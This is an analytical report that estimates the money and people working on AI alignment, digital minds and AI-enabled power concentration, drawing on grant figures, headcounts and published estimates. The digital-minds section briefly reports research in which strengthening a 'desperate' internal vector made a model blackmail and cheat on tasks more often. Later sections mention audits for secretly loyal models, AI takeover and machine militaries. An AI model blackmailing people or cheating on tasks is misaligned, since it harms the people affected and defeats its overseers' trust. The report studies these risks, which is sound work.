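Very little government money appears in these lists. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million for alignment research, but the bulletin mentions it only as something other funders contribute to. The fund's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences. Nobody has published how much each gave, so the government's share is unknown. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which pays university teams to work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Its current round offers awards of about $1.5 million over one year.

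Both programmes count as technical AI safety. A list of grantmakers also omits what government institutes spend on their own staff and computing, so the philanthropic totals understate the field's funding by an unknown amount. Companies' donations are also hard to add to the totals. Nvidia has promised computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. This comes to $50 million a year at Nvidia's own valuation, and Manifund leaves it out of the table.

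Spending inside AI companies is probably the largest omission. Epoch AI divides the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into computing for research and development, other computing, staff, and everything else. There is no category for safety, and Anthropic's staff costs are not available separately.

The share of a company's published research that is about safety gives an indirect indication of its spending on safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates how this share has changed over time at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It used a language model to judge from each publication's title how likely it was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. It cautions against comparing the companies directly, because a blog post on a company's website is not equivalent to an entry in an index of papers. Safety's share of publications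 is also probably higher than its share of the budget, because companies have commercial reasons to keep capabilities research secret and fewer reasons to hide safety research.

Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated how many people at the leading AI companies focus on safety and concluded that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. That suggests a few hundred people, or about 3.4 percent of the companies' staff by the column's tally. OpenAI had roughly 200 of them and xAI two or three. The tally does not define a safety role, so it may combine alignment researchers with people who test products for harmful answers.

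At MacAskill's figure of around $1 million a year for a new safety researcher, 300 people would cost $300 million a year before any spending on computing, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. The headcount and the cost per researcher are both weak estimates, and the average cost could be well above or below $1 million. Still, a total for alignment that leaves out the companies could plausibly be missing half the money.

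### The 2025 count of people

Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) is the most detailed public count of people working on AI safety. McAleese listed every AI safety organisation he knew of, with its founding year and an estimate of its full-time equivalents (FTEs). The technical list has 67 active organisations with 604 FTEs, and the non-technical list, which covers policy, governance and advocacy, has 49 organisations with 500 FTEs. The figure of 1,100 often quoted as the size of the field combines both lists, but only the technical list is relevant to technical alignment. Its largest categories are miscellaneous technical research, the safety of language models, and interpretability.

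For each organisation, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn and recent research, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. Nobody appears to have asked the organisations to confirm the numbers. At the large AI companies, he counted teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, judging their size partly from research agendas and papers. He estimated that Google DeepMind had 30 full-time equivalents (FTEs) on these teams.

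Readers found several errors. Apart Research, which runs hackathons and research programmes, appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. McAleese agreed this was a mistake. If the total of 604 includes both rows, the corrected figure is 564 or 594, depending on which row is right. The non-technical list includes all 25 of the Leverhulme Centre's FTEs, though only about six seem relevant.

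The list probably undercounts researchers by more than it overcounts them. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and another was surprised at how few researchers the list gave for DeepMind and Anthropic. McAleese acknowledged that he could be missing many employees who work on safety some of the time. Olson's tally also suggests an undercount. It gives OpenAI roughly 200 people, which would equal a third of the whole technical list, although some of them may not do research.

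A third reader noticed that estimates for past years keep rising. McAleese's 2022 analysis put the number of technical researchers in 2016 at under 50, while the 2025 analysis put it at over 100. The reader suggested that each new count finds people the previous one missed, and that if this pattern continues, the true figure for 2025 is 50 to 100 percent higher than the estimate, or about 900 to 1,200 FTEs. But McAleese had also changed how he estimates past numbers. He previously assumed that an organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its present size, and he now assumes that it has always had its present size. The 2025 analysis therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year since 2010. This change accounts for part of the upward revision, so the reader's correction is probably too large if it rests only on that revision.

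McAleese's model has technical FTEs growing by 21 percent a year and non-technical FTEs by about 30 percent. Because the model assumes that organisations never change size, these rates measure only the founding of new organisations and leave out hiring by existing ones. Actual growth must be faster whenever organisations expand after their first year, as most successful ones do. Comparing the 2025 figures directly with the 2022 estimate of about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs gives annual growth of 26 percent for technical work and 71 percent for non-technical work. Those rates overstate growth, because the 2025 list includes organisations that the earlier list missed.

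The output of training programmes also suggests faster growth than 21 percent a year, a rate that would add about 127 technical FTEs annually. MATS runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people and reports, according to Coefficient Giving, that over 80 percent of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. If 80 percent of the people in two cohorts did the same, that would supply about 160 people. Some of them do policy work, would have entered the field anyway, or leave it, but MATS is only one of many programmes.

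### Other estimates

80,000 Hours thinks 1,100 may be too low for AI safety as a whole, because it covers only organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. Its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* suggests that "a few thousand people" work on major AI risks, though not all of them focus on AI systems seeking power, the risk that alignment research mainly addresses. The larger figure therefore includes people who work on misuse and policy, and possibly some who work on power concentration. It has no published list of organisations behind it, so nobody can subtract those groups to find the number for alignment.

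A reader asked Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, how many people worked on each type of AI risk. Todd replied that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of accurate predictions), but that they had not been published. From his own knowledge of the organisations, he was fairly confident that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, worked on misalignment. He added that many of the other key risks receive less attention. This supports the first part of the neglect claim, that other problems get fewer resources, but Todd did not say how large the gap is.

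Todd's "thousands" is hard to reconcile with McAleese's 604. Some of the difference could come from support staff and governance researchers who work on misalignment without doing technical research. An older estimate shows how much such choices matter. Benjamin Hilton's *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (2023) arrived at about 400 people, with a 90 percent interval of 200 to 1,000. It is too old to use for the field's current size, but Hilton explained the method in unusual detail. He made three separate estimates:

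| Starting point | Technical safety (90% interval) | Governance and strategy (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of people and organisations | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Gavin Leech's estimate, which includes academics | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's earlier list | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

Hilton combined the three estimates using a geometric mean (the cube root of their product). This gives about 312 people in technical safety and 107 in governance, for a total of roughly 400, three-quarters of them technical. The estimate that includes relevant academic work is three times the one based on AI Watch, a much larger gap than a duplicate row or an outdated team page would cause.

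Hilton's figure of 400 excludes support staff. He estimated that around 800 more people worked in complementary roles, which would have tripled the total, but his 90 percent interval was very wide, from 2 to 2,357. If the ratio of support staff to researchers is similar today, a field with 1,000 researchers could employ a few thousand people, and Todd and McAleese would disagree much less than they seem to.

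No comparable public count for 2026 seems to exist. Increasing the 2025 figure by 21 percent gives about 730 technical FTEs, but large organisations are now expanding much faster. Epoch AI, for example, is roughly tripling its capacity. Funding has also grown faster than the estimated number of people. Dividing Coefficient Giving's broad commitments by McAleese's technical FTEs gives about $580,000 per person in 2025, and using the 730 estimate for 2026 gives about $1.4 million. These figures are not salaries, since much of the money is for later years and Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to spend more on computing as well as pay. But the jump would also be expected if the field had grown by much more than 21 percent.

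### Low, central and high figures

The funding figures below are philanthropic commitments. They exclude money from governments and AI companies, so total spending on the field may exceed even the high figure.

| Money | 2025 | 2026 | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $157m | About $450m | Technical AI safety grants by Coefficient Giving's specialist team |
| Central | $351m | About $1bn | Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
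| High | $566m | $1.85bn | All AI safety funding in Manifund's bulletin, with overlaps left in |

The low figure for 2026 assumes that the technical team's share of Coefficient Giving's commitments stays at 45 percent. In both years, the low and central figures leave out every other funder. The central figure also includes security and fieldbuilding grants that do not all help technical research, so its two errors roughly cancel. In 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $194 million outside its technical team, and the other funders gave $157 million, which happens to equal the low figure. If half of each amount supported technical work, adding those halves to the low figure would give about $333 million, close to the central figure of $351 million. The same calculation for 2026 gives about $1.15 billion. Counting only money spent in 2026 would lower that year's central figure to between $500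 million and $700 million.

For people, the figures are:

| People | Number | Date | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 564 FTEs | 2025 | McAleese's technical list without the larger Apart Research row |
| Central | About 1,000 FTEs | Late 2026 | Technical AI safety, allowing for growth and for missing company staff |
| High | About 3,000 people | Around 2026 | 80,000 Hours' "a few thousand", covering all major AI risks |

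The central figure of 1,000 people is a judgment. It starts from the 730 FTEs that McAleese's growth rate implies for 2026 and adds 200 to 300 for company researchers missing from the list. It also falls within the range of 900 to 1,200 that the pattern of past revisions suggests. The figure is too low if Todd's "thousands" refers to full-time technical researchers. As a count of alignment researchers in the strict sense, it is too high, because the 604 FTEs in the original list include people who work on jailbreaks, robustness and other parts of technical safety.

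## Money and people going to digital minds

Three published estimates put the number of people working on digital minds at a few dozen, but none lists their names. The only published funding total is a guess. The field is so small that one new organisation can noticeably change either figure, so the estimates need checking against organisations' staff pages and accounts.

### The published estimates

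The oldest estimate is in 80,000 Hours' *Understanding the moral status of digital minds*. 80,000 Hours knew of "maybe only a few dozen people" focusing on the most impactful questions, whether or not they did so full-time, as of early 2024 according to the summary and mid-2024 according to the main text. The estimate excludes many philosophers who study consciousness but not the practical questions AI raises. 80,000 Hours also knew of little dedicated funding.

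In May 2025, a grantmaker at Longview Philanthropy gave a similar number when announcing new grants, writing that there were "only a few dozen people working full-time on these questions" (zdgroff, 2025, *Digital sentience funding opportunities*). Counting only full-time workers is a stricter definition, so if both statements were right, the field had probably grown. A grantmaker should know who works in such a small field, but the announcement was also meant to attract applicants, which gave the grantmaker a reason to stress how few people there were.

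The third estimate comes from Noah Birnbaum's *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* (January 2026), which put the field at probably fewer than 50 full-time workers, with funding "probably in the low millions". Birnbaum drew on reading and conversations, and listed the number of people in the field as an open question.

The three estimates are not fully independent. None cites another as the source of its number, but all come from people connected to effective altruism, who read the same material and meet at the same events. Birnbaum's reading list, for example, includes the 80,000 Hours profile. Agreement among the estimates is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent counts would be.

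Attendance at events gives a rough check on the number of people in the field. Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies the possible wellbeing of AI systems, invited about 30 "key thinkers" to a workshop in early 2025. About 150 people came to its conference that November, but Birnbaum thought the number of full-time equivalents in the field was much lower.

### A count by organisation

The count below covers paid work on whether AI systems have experiences or interests, on how to treat them if they might, and on building the field that studies these questions. People who split their time count only for the share they spend on this work. The count excludes neuroscientists who study brains, companies that build brain emulations, and students on short part-time programmes.

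The figures are judgments for late 2026, based on named staff, job adverts, budgets and publications.

| Organisation or group | Evidence | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleos AI | Five named staff, and hiring in 2026 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Rethink Priorities' AI Cognition Initiative | Part of a team that spent about $825,000 in 2025 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy | Five people, mostly shared with animal programmes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
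| Cambridge Digital Minds | A director, an online course and governance research | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Sentience Institute | Surveys and papers on public attitudes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| PRISM | A podcast, a beginner's guide and a map of the field | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reciprocal Research | A director, research talks and a documentary | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Anthropic | One named welfare researcher and a later vacancy | 1 | 3 | 5 |
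| Google, including DeepMind | Papers and a conference, but no known dedicated post | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Other universities | Many authors, mostly part-time on this subject | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| Fellows and new grantees | Two Longview funding rounds | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Grantmakers and fellowship organisers | Small shares of several people's time | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Groups with wider or unclear aims | AE Studio, Conscium, Sentient Futures and the California Institute for Machine Consciousness | 0 | 4 | 12 |
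| Sum | | 16 | 43 | 85 |

Eleos appears to be the largest group devoted entirely to digital minds. The job site Built In's *Eleos AI Research* lists four employees, probably an undercount. Digital Minds Newsletter's *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*, from June 2026, names four senior staff: Robert Long, Rosie Campbell, Dillon Plunkett and Patrick Butlin. A fifth person, Larissa Schiavo, appeared on a podcast for Eleos in 2025. Eleos was hiring research scientists and a head of operations in June 2026.

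The website of the NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy lists five people, including a doctoral student, and nine affiliated professors. Counting all 14 as working full-time on digital minds would be too high, at seven times the central estimate. Four of the five also work for NYU's Wild Animal Welfare Program, and the centre's *Research Agenda* covers invertebrates as well as AI.

Rethink Priorities' budget is a better guide to its staff numbers than the names on its papers, because some of those people are outside collaborators. *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (Davis, kierangreig and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the Worldview Investigations team would spend $825,000 in 2025, enough for five or six people at $150,000 each. The team also compares causes and studies how willing AI systems are to take risks, so the central estimate assigns about half of its staff to digital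 minds.

In September 2024, Anthropic hired Kyle Fish to work on model welfare (Transformer, *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher*). It announced a research programme in *Exploring model welfare* (2025) and then advertised for another researcher. The central estimate of three assumes that Anthropic filled that post and other employees contribute some of their time.

Some of those other employees work on interpretability. Their team identified 171 "emotion vectors" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are internal patterns of activity that affect how the model behaves. Strengthening the "desperate" vector made blackmail and cheating on tasks more common, while strengthening "calm" made them less common. This research bears on both welfare and safety, but a headcount of welfare staff leaves out the people who did it. The table also omits the Center for AI Safety, which published an index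 of how far AI systems behave as though things can go well or badly for them.

The estimates for academics, fellows and groups with wider aims are the least certain. Together they make up 17 of the 43 FTEs in the central column and 42 of the 85 in the high column. Among the groups with wider aims, Sentient Futures organises events about animals as well as AI, and AE Studio's research on subjective experience in language models is only part of its work. Some fellows may also be academics already counted in the university row.

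The total is unlikely to be near 16 or 85, because every row would have to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the combined range would be about 34 to 59 FTEs. A range of 30 to 70 is safer, because the same assumptions about part-time work affect several rows and the table may miss entire organisations. The central estimate is about 45. That estimate fits Birnbaum's "fewer than 50", although Birnbaum was counting full-time workers rather than adding up part-time work.

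### The Digital Sentience Consortium

Longview hosts the Digital Sentience Consortium with two other funders, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund. According to Caviola, Saad and Millership (2026), in *Digital Minds in 2025*, its 2025 call was the first large-scale funding call specifically for work on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status. It offered three types of grant:

- **Research fellowships** were mainly for people with a doctorate or equivalent experience in a technical subject. They covered salary, travel and computing for projects such as testing whether AI models can report accurately on their own internal states.
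- **Career transition fellowships** paid a living stipend to people moving into the field, including graduate students, AI researchers, policy researchers and people planning to start a nonprofit.
- **Project grants** could fund new organisations, programmes at existing institutions, conferences, and work on governance or public communication.

The announcement gave no total budget or grant sizes, and the amount of funding is still unknown. Longview opened another round in 2026 with similar tracks and a 10 July deadline. It was especially interested in AI introspection, legal and governance frameworks, interactions and trade between AI agents, and field-building.

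Longview's private fund for digital minds is open to donors who give more than $100,000. In November 2026, Manifund found that the fund had no live page on Longview's website and that the link to it led to an error. Longview directed over $75 million across all its causes in 2025 but publishes no figure for this fund.

Macroscopic is an even larger unknown. It may give $100 million in 2026, but it does not publish how much of that is for AI welfare. Its grants range from $100,000 to $15 million, so a single $15 million grant could exceed everything else the field receives in a year. The only AI programme named on its staff page is AI governance, which is weak evidence that welfare gets a small share.

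### Money from budgets and staff

Public figures account for only about $1.3 million a year of core funding:

- **Eleos:** about $762,000, its revenue for 2024. This comes from Impala's *Eleos AI Research Inc*, an AI-generated profile of the charity, which puts its annual budget at only about $300,000.
- **Rethink Priorities:** about $410,000, if half of the Worldview Investigations team's 2025 spending went to digital minds.
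- **NYU:** about $135,000, if the centre spends 4.5 percent of its $6 million endowment each year and half of that goes to AI.

The $1.3 million figure combines income and spending from different years. It also leaves out the consortium, which is probably the most important source of funding dedicated to digital minds.

Staff costs suggest a higher total than Birnbaum's "low millions". If 50 full-time workers shared $3 million, each would have $60,000 to cover salary, computing and overheads. Eleos AI Research's job advert, *Research Scientist*, offered between $201,634 and $428,982 in salary alone. Birnbaum's figure could still be right for philanthropic grants, since AI companies and universities pay some of these people from their own budgets.

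Removing the company staff and the "other universities" row from the central count leaves 31 FTEs. Employing them would cost about $5.4 million a year at an average of $175,000 each, which allows for academics, organisers and fellows who cost less than a machine-learning researcher in Berkeley. At $250,000 each, the total would be $7.8 million.

Like the alignment figures, these estimates exclude spending inside AI companies, such as Anthropic's on salaries and computing for model welfare.

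### Consciousness science, philosophy of mind and animal sentience

The core field draws on much larger fields, but the sources give only limited evidence of their size. One survey of attendees at the annual conference of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness received 166 responses, almost four times the central count for core work. That is a minimum for consciousness science, because many researchers would have skipped the conference or the survey. The size of philosophy of mind is harder to estimate. A 2020 survey asked more than 1,000 professional philosophers about AI consciousness, but they came from all areas of philosophy.

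Neuroscience also receives far more money than digital minds. Astera Institute plans to spend over $600 million over ten years on how the brain produces conscious experience, cognition and intelligent behaviour, according to Caviola and colleagues. That would average about $60 million a year, roughly 11 times the central estimate for core digital-minds funding. Counting it at a weight of 0.01 would add $0.6 million a year to the total, and a weight of 0.1 would add $6 million, more than doubling it. The right weight depends on how much of the research helps us understand AI.

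Theories of consciousness carry over best to AI. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that a mind is conscious when specialised processes share information through a common "workspace", a structure that researchers can look for in an AI system. In 2023, Patrick Butlin and 18 co-authors turned several such theories into a list of indicators and compared AI systems with it. They concluded that no current system was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the indicators. Experiments on human brains can therefore help show which theories, and so which indicators, deserve more weight.

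This only works if consciousness depends on how a system processes information. Some philosophers think it depends on biology. Peter Godfrey-Smith, for instance, argues that large-scale patterns of activity in nervous systems probably matter, and that ordinary computers lack them whatever program they run. If so, brain research could still help by showing that current AI hardware is a poor candidate for consciousness, but it would not provide a checklist for inspecting a language model.

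Measurements of brain activity apply less well to language models, which have no neurons to record. David Chalmers proposes looking for computational correlates of consciousness, the counterpart of the neural correlates that brain scientists study. He warns that any correlate general enough to cover all systems is far more speculative than what we know about humans.

If an animal gives something up to avoid an injury, that is some evidence that it feels pain, partly because it shares an evolutionary history with us and has a similar nervous system. Researchers have given language models comparable choices involving imaginary pain. But the models learned from a lot of human writing about pain, so they could make the same choices without feeling anything. Their statements about themselves are unreliable for the same reason.

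The philosopher Ned Block argues that views that allow for conscious AI systems conflict with views that allow for consciousness in simple animals. If he is right, strong evidence of consciousness in insects could make consciousness in AI systems less likely.

Methods for acting under uncertainty carry over more easily from animals to AI. Jonathan Birch, who works on sentience, recommends taking precautions in proportion to the risk, without first settling whether an animal or AI system is sentient. The UK's Animal Sentience Committee, which reports on how government policy affects animals, is also a possible model for AI.

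Theories and precautionary methods should therefore get some weight, but most individual experiments should get very little. The totals for the field include only core work because nobody has a reliable count of the adjacent researchers.

### Growth in 2025 and 2026

The field had hardly any dedicated institutions in early 2024. Eleos launched that October, a month after Fish joined Anthropic. PRISM and the California Institute for Machine Consciousness followed in 2025, and AI for Animals became Sentient Futures and added digital minds to its remit. By June 2026, the Digital Minds Newsletter was also covering Cambridge Digital Minds and Reciprocal Research, which were not among the organisations in its review of 2025.

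A list of new organisations overstates growth if it ignores closures and moves. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which had worked on digital minds, closed in 2025, and Butlin, who had worked there, is now at Eleos. Campbell's move from OpenAI to Eleos comes closer to adding someone new to the field, because she had previously worked on AI policy and dangerous capabilities.

Training has also expanded. Three Eleos staff mentored MATS fellows in 2026, and the Future Impact Group supported fellows working on digital sentience. But large gaps remain. Lucius Caviola and Austin Smith interviewed 29 experts about what society should do while it remains uncertain whether AI is conscious. Their 2026 post, *Digital Minds Governance*, says that work on this question "barely exists as a field".

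More funders are also interested in digital minds. 80,000 Hours had said the field had few major funders, if any, but by January 2026 Macroscopic expected to expand its grantmaking significantly. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, also appeared open to digital-minds grants that Coefficient Giving recommended. Neither funder had published an amount.

The published estimates use different definitions, so they do not provide a reliable growth rate. If the "few dozen" people of 2024 amounted to 25 FTEs, growth to 45 in 2026 would be about 34 percent a year. If they amounted to 35 FTEs, it would be about 13 percent a year.

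### Low, central and high figures

| Core work on digital minds | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, late 2026 | 30 FTEs | 45 FTEs | 70 FTEs |
| Philanthropic money, 2025 | $1.3m | $3m | $6m |
| Philanthropic money, 2026 | $2m | $5.4m | $15m |

The low estimate for 2025 is the amount that publicly available numbers can account for, and the central estimate is an interpretation of Birnbaum's "low millions". For 2026, the low estimate assumes 18 philanthropically funded FTEs at $120,000 each, and the central estimate assumes 31 at $175,000. The high estimate for each year adds a tenth of Macroscopic's giving to the central estimate. That tenth is an assumption, and some of the money may already be paying for staff counted in the central estimate.

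The 2026 figures are closer to yearly spending than to commitments. Commitments could be well above $5.4 million if Longview or Macroscopic awarded large multi-year grants that year.

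## Money and people going to AI-enabled power concentration

About as few people work on AI-enabled power concentration as on digital minds. The money is harder to count, because one funder recommended $39 million in 2026 under the labels "freedom" and "fairness", and much of that may have nothing to do with this problem. Courts, legislatures and watchdogs also exist partly to stop anyone from gaining unchecked power, so any total depends on a judgment about how much of what these institutions do would still help if the people seizing power had AI to do their work for them.

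### The 80,000 Hours estimate and the $4 million programme

In her 2025 profile for 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar estimated that "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" work on the problem, and that even fewer do so full time. Hadshar co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups and probably knows most of these people. The profile lists six organisations that have researched the problem or taken an interest in it: Forethought, the Institute for Law & AI, the Future of Life Institute, the Future of Life Foundation, and two groups that mostly do technical safety research, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. It doesn't give the number of people working on the problem at each one.

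The number also depends on what counts as power concentration. Hadshar's *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing the profile, notes that some people worry only about one person or a small group taking charge, while others also worry about hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power. Some see no important difference between a takeover by humans and one by AI. Anyone who takes that view could count most alignment research as work on power concentration, and the gap between the two fields would disappear.

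A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving commented under the post that the work would be hard for "the first 50 people", and hoped that ten times as many would be doing useful work on the problem by 2027. This suggests the field had not yet reached 50 people, though the grantmaker wasn't giving a count. At least one researcher in the field has estimated that only about a dozen people work on it full-time.

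As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of one public grant round in this area, worth $4 million, and said that more money was available privately. This was almost certainly the Future of Life Institute's programme, because the amount and subject match those in the institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, offered up to $4 million, reviewed applications in two batches in 2024 and funded 13 projects. It expected to give most projects between $100,000 and $500,000, for up to three years.

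The institute describes nine of the projects. Three are clearly core work:

- Formation Research is building a model to forecast how likely different kinds of lock-in are.
- One team is developing an index of how AI enables power concentration under different types of government, including mature democracies.
- Another is reviewing laws on AI-enabled mass surveillance to find the most likely routes to power concentration.

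A fourth, a series in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on how AI developers gain influence over politics, information and the military, could also count as core. The rest are adjacent. The newsrooms CalMatters and The Markup are tracking AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions. The Institute for Security and Technology is working with the Institute for Law & AI on when national security should affect antitrust decisions. OpenMined is building a system that lets publishers keep control of their data and charge AI companies for each query. The Center for AI Safety is seeking research on safeguards that users can't easily remove from open models. The AI institute Mila is testing defences against AI manipulation of online discussions, though this work belongs more under epistemic disruption.

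If three or four of every nine projects are core and the grants are of similar size, core work received $1.3 million to $1.8 million of the $4 million, or about $400,000 to $600,000 a year over three years. The institute has not opened a second round. According to Manifund, the institute's only open programme by November 2026 was for people who make online content about AI safety.

### A count by organisation

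The count below uses the same rules as the one for digital minds. It includes audits for secret loyalties but excludes general audits for hidden goals. Few of the groups in it work only on power concentration, so the figures for late 2026 are judgments based on publications, grants and stated programmes.

| Organisation or group | Evidence | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Research on coups and secret loyalties, alongside AI character and space | 3 | 5 | 8 |
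| Formation Research | Lock-in forecasts and secretly loyal test models | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| EuroSafeAI | A small group working on how AI centralises power | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Institute for Law & AI | Law-following AI and the antitrust project | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | Democratic control of AI | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Secret loyalties in government AI | 0 | 1 | 3 |
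| Apollo, Redwood and AI companies | Occasional papers and audits | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Future of Life Institute and Foundation | Grantmaking and related projects | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Other teams in the $4 million programme | The index and the surveillance review | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Universities and independent researchers | Authors of single papers, mostly part-time | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| New grantees in 2026 | Longview's grants and career funding | 0 | 6 | 15 |
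| Other grantmakers | Small shares of several people's time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Power concentration** | | **12** | **36** | **75** |
| **Gradual disempowerment** | ACS Research and the authors of the main papers | **3** | **8** | **15** |

As with digital minds, the true total is unlikely to be near either extreme. If the errors are independent, the range for power concentration is about 27 to 50 FTEs, though 20 to 60 is safer. The central figure of 36 is compatible with Hadshar's "few dozen", but she counted people in 2025, many of them part-time, so both can be right only if the field grew in 2026. The central figure includes six FTEs for new grantees on the assumption that it did, and would be 30 without them.

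Formation Research is also in McAleese's list of technical safety organisations, so adding this total to the alignment total would count its staff twice.

Gradual disempowerment has its own row because it overlaps with power concentration but is a different problem. Both can begin when AI replaces human workers and governments no longer depend on their citizens. But gradual disempowerment can end with no human in control, whereas in power concentration a few people always remain in charge. Gradual disempowerment can also happen without anyone seeking power, so an audit that catches an executive plotting to take power would not stop it.

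The central estimate of eight people is rough. ACS Research received $706,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, enough for four or five people, but it also does technical alignment research and may have other funders. The rest of the estimate allows for part-time work by researchers such as Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, and by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who wrote about the "intelligence curse". Drago and Laine argue that governments that live off AI revenue may neglect their people, as some oil states do. Hadshar treats the intelligence curse as a third, separate threat, and says it's unclear which of the three matters most.

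### New money in 2026

The most relevant new funding is Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on 2 July 2026. Longview asked for work on AI-enabled extreme power concentration and told applicants not to focus on AI safety, existing inequalities or technology policy in general. The twelve priority areas include secret loyalties, AI companies' own policies, government use of AI, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Nearly everything funded through the request should therefore count as core, except some work on tools for informing citizens, which overlaps with epistemic disruption.

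Longview gave no total budget. It expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year, for 6 to 18 months, and also offered career funding, usually for about three months. One grant in each of the twelve areas would cost $1.2 million to $24 million a year, so the budget for this round alone could be smaller than the 2024 programme's or several times as large. Announcing the round in *New RFP on extreme power concentration*, a Longview programme officer called the problem one of the most important and neglected in the world. Like the consortium's statement about digital minds, this was partly an appeal for applicants.

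Forethought has also tried to bring people into the field through its *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, which was open until February 2026 and offered possible seed funding, introductions to funders and help setting up projects. People with no relevant expertise and no project in mind could respond.

The GTR AI Safety Fund launched in September 2026 with €50 million from the German investor Jan Beckers, to be spent over three to seven years, or between €7 million and €17 million a year. Manifund lists six areas for the fund: power concentration, loss of control, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, international agreements, and AI's gradual effects on people and society. The fund backs people rather than set projects and has no stated quota for each area, but an equal split of the roughly $10 million expected for 2026 would give power concentration $1.7 million. The foundation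 behind the fund has previously funded groups including Apollo Research, which mostly does technical safety research, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, whose work could help expose a power grab as well as an accident.

### The Freedom and Fairness tracks

The largest amounts that could be mistaken for core funding came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In its 2026 main round, the fund recommended $31.22 million through a Freedom Track and $8.02 million through a Fairness Track. It had budgeted $2 million to $4 million for each. The total of $39.24 million is nearly ten times the whole 2024 programme on power concentration.

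The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Freedom and Fairness tracks cover much more than AI-enabled power concentration. The fund's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* calls a society free when people can pursue their goals without arbitrary interference from those in power, and fair when morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's chances in life. The fund created the tracks in 2024 because it thought both values were important but tended to attract support from only one side of politics. For 2026, it asked Freedom applicants how to avoid "concentrations of authority" in governments, companies and elsewhere, which could describe work directly on AI-enabled power concentration. It asked Fairness applicants how AI could empower the disempowered, which would also cover a project that gives poor communities better access to AI.

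The track totals don't show how much went to projects that fit even these definitions. Applicants can flag a proposal for a track, but the recommenders in every track may fund any eligible application. The Freedom total is therefore the amount that three people who care about freedom recommended, and it could include alignment projects. The Freedom Track had already funded alignment work in 2025, when it supplied $97,000 of the $165,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for a network of researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems. That was more than twice as much as the Main Track supplied.

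The 2025 grants are a better guide. Four of them were identified earlier as wholly or partly relevant, leaving out Rethink Priorities, whose relevant work is on AI consciousness. They make up 0.9 percent of that year's money if only the two core organisations count, 1.7 percent if a fifth of each mixed grant also counts, and 5.2 percent if all four count in full. Those shares of the $63.13 million recommended in the 2026 main round come to about $550,000, $1.1 million and $3.3 million. The true figure could be higher if the Freedom Track's growth reflects new interest in the problem, but counting the two tracks in full would probably overstate core funding more than tenfold. It would also count the money twice, because the fund's $64 million for 2026 is already part of the high estimate for AI safety.

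### Which existing safeguards would still work

Many people in government, law, academia and civil society already work to keep power in check. The US federal courts alone employ roughly 30,000 people. Counting each of them as 0.001 of a core worker would add the equivalent of 30 core workers and nearly double the size of the field, so the estimate depends heavily on how well these institutions would withstand AI-enabled power concentration.

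Would-be dictators have usually been held in check by their need for people who can refuse to cooperate. Longview calls the loss of this check "coalition substitution", and it could affect officials, judges and intelligence officers as well as soldiers. Coups already need few active participants. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. According to 80,000 Hours, such small groups can win by keeping everyone else from coordinating against them. The main protection is therefore the much larger number of armed people who could step in, and a military of obedient machines would not have them.

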